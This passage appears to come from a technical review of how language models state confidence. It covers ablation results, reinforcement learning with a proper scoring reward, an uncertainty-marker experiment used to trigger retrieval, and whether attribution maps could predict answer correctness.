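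They report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the changed models could separate right answers from wrong ones. Mean ablation left Llama with a Brier score of 0.161 on PopQA. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that was right on one question in five and always stated 20% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.16 and an ECE of zero. If Llama's accuracy was near that level, the intervention may have done little more than lower all its stated confidences to match its accuracy.

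### Training models to express uncertainty

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, changed stated confidence by training instead. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. An answer with a stated confidence of *p* earns 2*p* − *p*² if it is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is

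$$q(2p - p^2) + (1-q)(-p^2) = 2pq - p^2$$

This is highest at *p* = *q*, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. The maximum is *q*², so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

On factual questions, training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The trained model must also have given right answers higher confidence, on average, than wrong ones, because stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would have been perfectly calibrated but would have produced a worse Brier score of 0.230.

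Guo and colleagues compared the training with alternatives that need less computation on five sets of questions. One alternative, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as the confidence score.

| Method | Exact match | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| P(True) | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
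| Temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Training with the confidence reward | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

The last column makes the trained model look somewhat better than it is. Most answers were wrong, so stating low confidence every time would also have brought the figure to zero.

Training left the geometry of the model's hidden states nearly unchanged in every layer at the tokens that express confidence, and the probabilities of other tokens barely changed. Guo and colleagues conclude that the original model already had a weak internal signal of its reliability, and that training connected this signal more clearly to the stated number. This fits with the circuit Zhao and colleagues found. If the components that produce the number are mostly insensitive to correctness, a model can have such a signal elsewhere and still state a high number by default. The two teams did not test this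 explanation on the same model.

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a marker for uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and earned 0 with it. The marker is in effect a confidence score with two values, because using it gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being right, *q*, is below about 57% (where 3.5*q* > 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*)).

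After this training, 58.7% of wrong answers contained the marker, up from 38.0%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of this gain may reflect better formatting, because responses with a proper answer line also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%. The researchers then added a probe on the hidden states around the marker to decide when to retrieve more information. Together, the marker and probe flagged 88% of wrong answers, and 80% of flagged answers were wrong, compared with 53% of all answers. These figures show that the marker helps identify unreliable answers, but not that it appears at the step where the reasoning goes wrong.

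Confidence was more useful for controlling retrieval in these tests than in those by Lee and colleagues. Retrieving for every question made the original model worse on two of the five collections, so choosing when to retrieve mattered. The model trained to state its confidence retrieved for 48% of questions and got 41.6% exactly right, compared with 28.4% when the original model retrieved every time.

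### Which of these signals are input maps

None of these signals is a saliency map of the input. Token probabilities describe the model's output, and attention-weighted uncertainty ranks the answer's tokens before reducing them to one number. A probe scores a whole attempt at a problem or a step within it. The confidence circuit comes from an attribution method, but that method scores connections inside the model. Temperature Scope, one of the Jacobian Scopes, does score the tokens of a prompt, but by their influence on how sharp the next prediction is, not on whether an answer is right.

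TSLD is a difference between averages of logits, so a method such as AttnLRP or integrated gradients could trace it back to the tokens of the prompt, which include the model's own answer. The resulting map of stated confidence might show whether the confidence comes from the question, the answer or the wording of the request for a number. Zhao and colleagues found that wording matters, since only six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same when they rephrased the request.

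None of the five studies tests whether a map of the prompt's tokens predicts how often answers are right. The calibrators that use attributions as input come closer to such a test, but they mainly improved discrimination. To test the link directly, researchers would have to turn each map into a probability, check that probability against new answers, and show that it improves on sequence likelihood or stated confidence alone.
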